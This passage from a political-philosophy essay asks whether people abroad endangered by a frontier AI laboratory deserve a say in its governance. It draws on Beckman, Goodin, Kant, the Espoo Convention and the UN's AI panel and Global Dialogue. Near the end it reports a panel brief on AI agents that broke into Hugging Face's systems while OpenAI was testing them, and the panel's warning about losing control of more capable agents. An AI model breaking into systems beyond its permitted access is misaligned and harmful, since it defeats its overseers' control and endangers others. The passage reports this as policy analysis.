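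A's legislature clearly ought to be democratic, so only the presumption is in doubt. On the legal-authority reading, Mara is not a subject of the laboratory rules, so the presumption is against including her. But Beckman thinks strong enough reasons can defeat this presumption too. A serious risk to her life seems a good candidate for such a reason, so his theory could allow her to be included as an exception.

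On the factual-power reading, the presumption favors including Mara, so A needs a sufficient reason to exclude her. A has a good reason to deny her a full vote. If the United States let everyone at risk elect Congress, Americans would make up about 4 percent of the electorate, and foreigners would decide their taxes and schools. But this does not justify denying her every other kind of say.

### Five kinds of say

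- **Vote:** Mara helps make the decision, though others can outvote her.
- **Veto:** She can block the decision on her own.
- **Representation:** Someone who answers to her, or to people like her, takes part on her behalf.
- **Consultation:** The decision-makers must hear her first but can then do as they like.
- **Right to contest:** She can challenge the decision before an independent body that can suspend it or send it back.

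Representation can be combined with the others, since a representative may have a vote, a veto or only the right to speak. In the US House of Representatives, for example, delegates from Guam and other territories can speak and vote in committee but cannot vote on the final passage of a bill. Fung and Gray also count laws that make decision-makers review how their decisions affect people as a weak form of influence, though under such a law Mara would take no part herself.

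A veto would best protect Mara from the model, but it would also give her power over everyone else. If the model could help find a cure for a deadly disease, patients' access to that help would depend on her decision. Giving the veto to B's government would be less extreme. But if nearly two hundred governments each had a veto, any of them could demand concessions in return for its consent.

Some foreigners already have a right to be consulted. The Espoo Convention of 1991 covers projects such as nuclear power stations. If a project is likely to do significant harm across a border, the state planning it must let the public in the affected country take part in the environmental assessment, on terms equivalent to those for its own public. It must take their comments into account, but it still makes the decision. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. A similar treaty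 on frontier models could give Mara a hearing before a training run, though A could still go ahead despite any objections.

### Where Mara could have a say

| Place | What the legal-authority reading requires | What the factual-power reading requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lawmaking | A say in rules that A addresses to her, such as a hacking law | Some control over the rules on dangerous models | A's voters would have to grant it and could take it back |
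| The company's decisions | A say for the staff, if companies ought to be democratic | A say for outsiders in decisions that endanger them | Rival laboratories could create the same danger without asking her |
| A new international body | A say for whomever its rules address | A say for everyone who depends on it for protection | A would have to join, and then comply |

In A's legislature, foreign delegates could speak and vote only on bills about AI safety. This would keep them out of decisions about schools, but someone would have to decide which bills count as AI safety bills. A might see a subsidy for computer chips as industrial policy, while B sees it as a safety question.

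The company matters because it often decides first. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of experts appointed by the UN, reports that private firms produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. These firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

A legislature can give people who own no shares a say in a company. In Germany, employees have half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers. But only staff in Germany help choose the employee representatives. In 2017 the EU's highest court allowed Germany to leave out people who work for a German group's subsidiaries in other EU countries. A board seat for exposed foreigners would go much further, since they don't work for the company. It is also unclear who would choose their representative. If the company did, Mara would still depend on its goodwill.

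In Fung and Gray's volume, Goodin proposes a higher tier of government with limited powers. Everyone whom a state's laws and policies affect or bind across its borders would help elect representatives to that tier, while local voters would still decide local matters. Mara could then vote on frontier models without voting on A's schools.

Goodin would give each person one vote. He thinks this is fair when a body handles so many different matters that people's stakes roughly balance out, but he doubts that it is fair for a special-purpose body such as a school board. A body that dealt only with the risk of human extinction might be an exception, because everyone's life is at stake. If it also decided who could sell AI models, the stakes would be much less equal.

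### What a world regulator would change

Suppose governments create an AI regulator that can issue binding rules to people everywhere. It forbids anyone from training a model above a certain size, or helping someone else do so, without a license. A treaty gives the regulator this power, it claims the right to be obeyed, most people accept that claim, and the rule addresses everyone. This meets all four of Beckman's conditions, so Mara is a subject of the regulator. If the regulator ought to be democratic, she has a presumptive claim to a say in it.

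Beckman's limit on foreign authority does not block this result, because here every state has agreed to recognize the regulator's claim.

On the legal-authority reading, then, Mara has no claim to a say while no regulator exists, even though A's laboratory can endanger her. She would gain one once a regulator forbids her to train a dangerous model, something she never intended to do.

The claim would also depend on how governments drafted the treaty. If the rules addressed only states, as binding UN Security Council decisions generally do, B would be the subject and Mara would have to rely on B's government. If they addressed only laboratories, the laboratories would have the claim. The regulator might protect her equally well under all three designs.

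A defender can reply that people can claim a say only once an authority exists, just as nobody could claim a vote in European elections before there were European institutions. That is right, but it means that the regulator's absence is not a democratic fault on this reading. A government could block the treaty and leave billions of people without a claim, without excluding anyone who was entitled to a say. Beckman could answer, as he does about tyranny, that the reasons for creating a lawful order don't depend on claims to a say.

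On the factual-power reading, Mara already has a claim against A. If the regulator could stop the laboratory, she would also have a claim against the regulator, even if its rules addressed only governments, and that claim would cover a decision to license a dangerous project. A license is not a rule addressed to Mara, so the legal-authority reading gives her no separate claim to a say in it. In practice, helping to elect the people who ran the regulator would give her some influence over both its rules and its licenses.

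Whether the regulator should be democratic is also debatable. It might have to stop a training run within hours, and many democracies leave urgent or technical decisions to experts, as they do with interest rates. But elected politicians usually set a central bank's goals and choose its leaders. Similarly, experts could make the regulator's daily decisions, and representatives of the people at risk could decide how much danger to allow.

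### Whether there is a duty to create one

It may seem that A owes people like Mara protection from the danger and not a say in how to provide it. Immanuel Kant's argument for a common legal order, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), suggests a reply. In outline:

1. People share a finite planet and cannot avoid affecting one another.
2. Without common laws and courts, each party acts on its own judgment of what is right, and in a dispute the stronger party can impose its judgment.
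3. This leaves everyone's rights insecure, even if everyone means well.
4. People therefore have a duty to enter a common legal order.

A's officials may sincerely believe that a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone is acceptable, and B's that it is monstrous. Without a common authority to settle the question, A's view prevails because the laboratory is in A. Promising Mara protection does not solve this, because the two governments disagree about how much protection is enough.

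In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant added that people wrong their neighbors by living near them without a common law, even if they have attacked nobody. The neighbors may insist that these people either join them in a common legal order or move away.

Goodin criticizes the proximity principle, the idea that people who live near each other should vote together. If neighbors are defined by their dealings with each other rather than by distance, a laboratory on another continent could be a neighbor. But Mara has no regular dealings with the laboratory and may never have any, though it could affect her deeply. Goodin does allow that one unlikely encounter, such as with an oncologist, can matter more than many everyday ones.

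Goodin argues for a common authority partly because standing rules take less effort than negotiating each time the same kind of dispute arises. Laboratories keep training new models, so this argument supports common rules for frontier models, but not a common government for everything else A and B do. Warren also wants new institutions where no existing one answers to the people affected, and counts the Paris climate agreement as a step in that direction.

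Kant himself recommended only a voluntary league that states could leave. He thought that nobody could rightfully force states under a world government, because they already had a legal order of their own, and he feared that it would become a despotism. A voluntary league would not protect Mara if A left it. But a regulator that could overrule A might need control over the world's supply of advanced chips, and could then have more power over her than the laboratory ever had.

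So unchecked power can ground a duty to create a common institution, but only one with narrow powers and strong checks of its own. Instead of creating one, A could give up the dangerous project, which would be its equivalent of moving away.

Kant's argument supports common laws for Mara but not a vote on them. He thought women and servants should live under laws without voting on them. The legal-authority reading can supply the missing step. The danger A poses to Mara is a reason to create the regulator, and the regulator's claim to her obedience is then a reason to include her.

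### What the UN offers now

No international body can issue binding rules on frontier AI to people everywhere. In August 2025 the UN created two bodies with much weaker powers: a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), limits both to non-military uses of AI, so a threat by A's armed forces to use AI against B's power grid would probably be outside their scope.

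The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

The panel has two members from the United States, two from China and 36 from other countries. By its figures, the United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. The panel is therefore far more inclusive than the industry it studies. But its members serve in a personal capacity, so even a member from B would not represent Mara in the sense defined above.

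The panel's job is to publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with shorter briefs. Because it only gives expert advice, it has no subjects on Beckman's account, so nobody gains a claim to inclusion in it by being subject to it.

The Dialogue is open to every UN member state and meets for up to two days a year. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, held in Geneva in July 2026. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs found growing agreement that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

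B's delegates and campaign groups can raise Mara's concerns at these meetings. Of the five kinds of say, this is closest to consultation, but it is weaker than what the Espoo Convention provides, because A does not have to present a decision to the Dialogue before making it or take account of what anyone says there.

Many governments are also poorly placed to use such a forum. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. It adds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel could help by giving B evidence that does not come from A or the laboratory.

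In September the panel published its first brief, about AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a statement on the brief, the panel says that stopping these agents does not guarantee that humans can keep control of more capable ones. It also warns that a local failure could spread to other countries, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

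Neither UN body can inspect a laboratory, rule on a complaint from Mara or halt a training run. The next Dialogue will be in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs will also hold talks among governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies during a review in the session that begins in September 2027.

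Governments disagree about whether the UN should do more. When the General Assembly voted on the panel, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, called for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a serious overreach of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer reports that the United States also said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.
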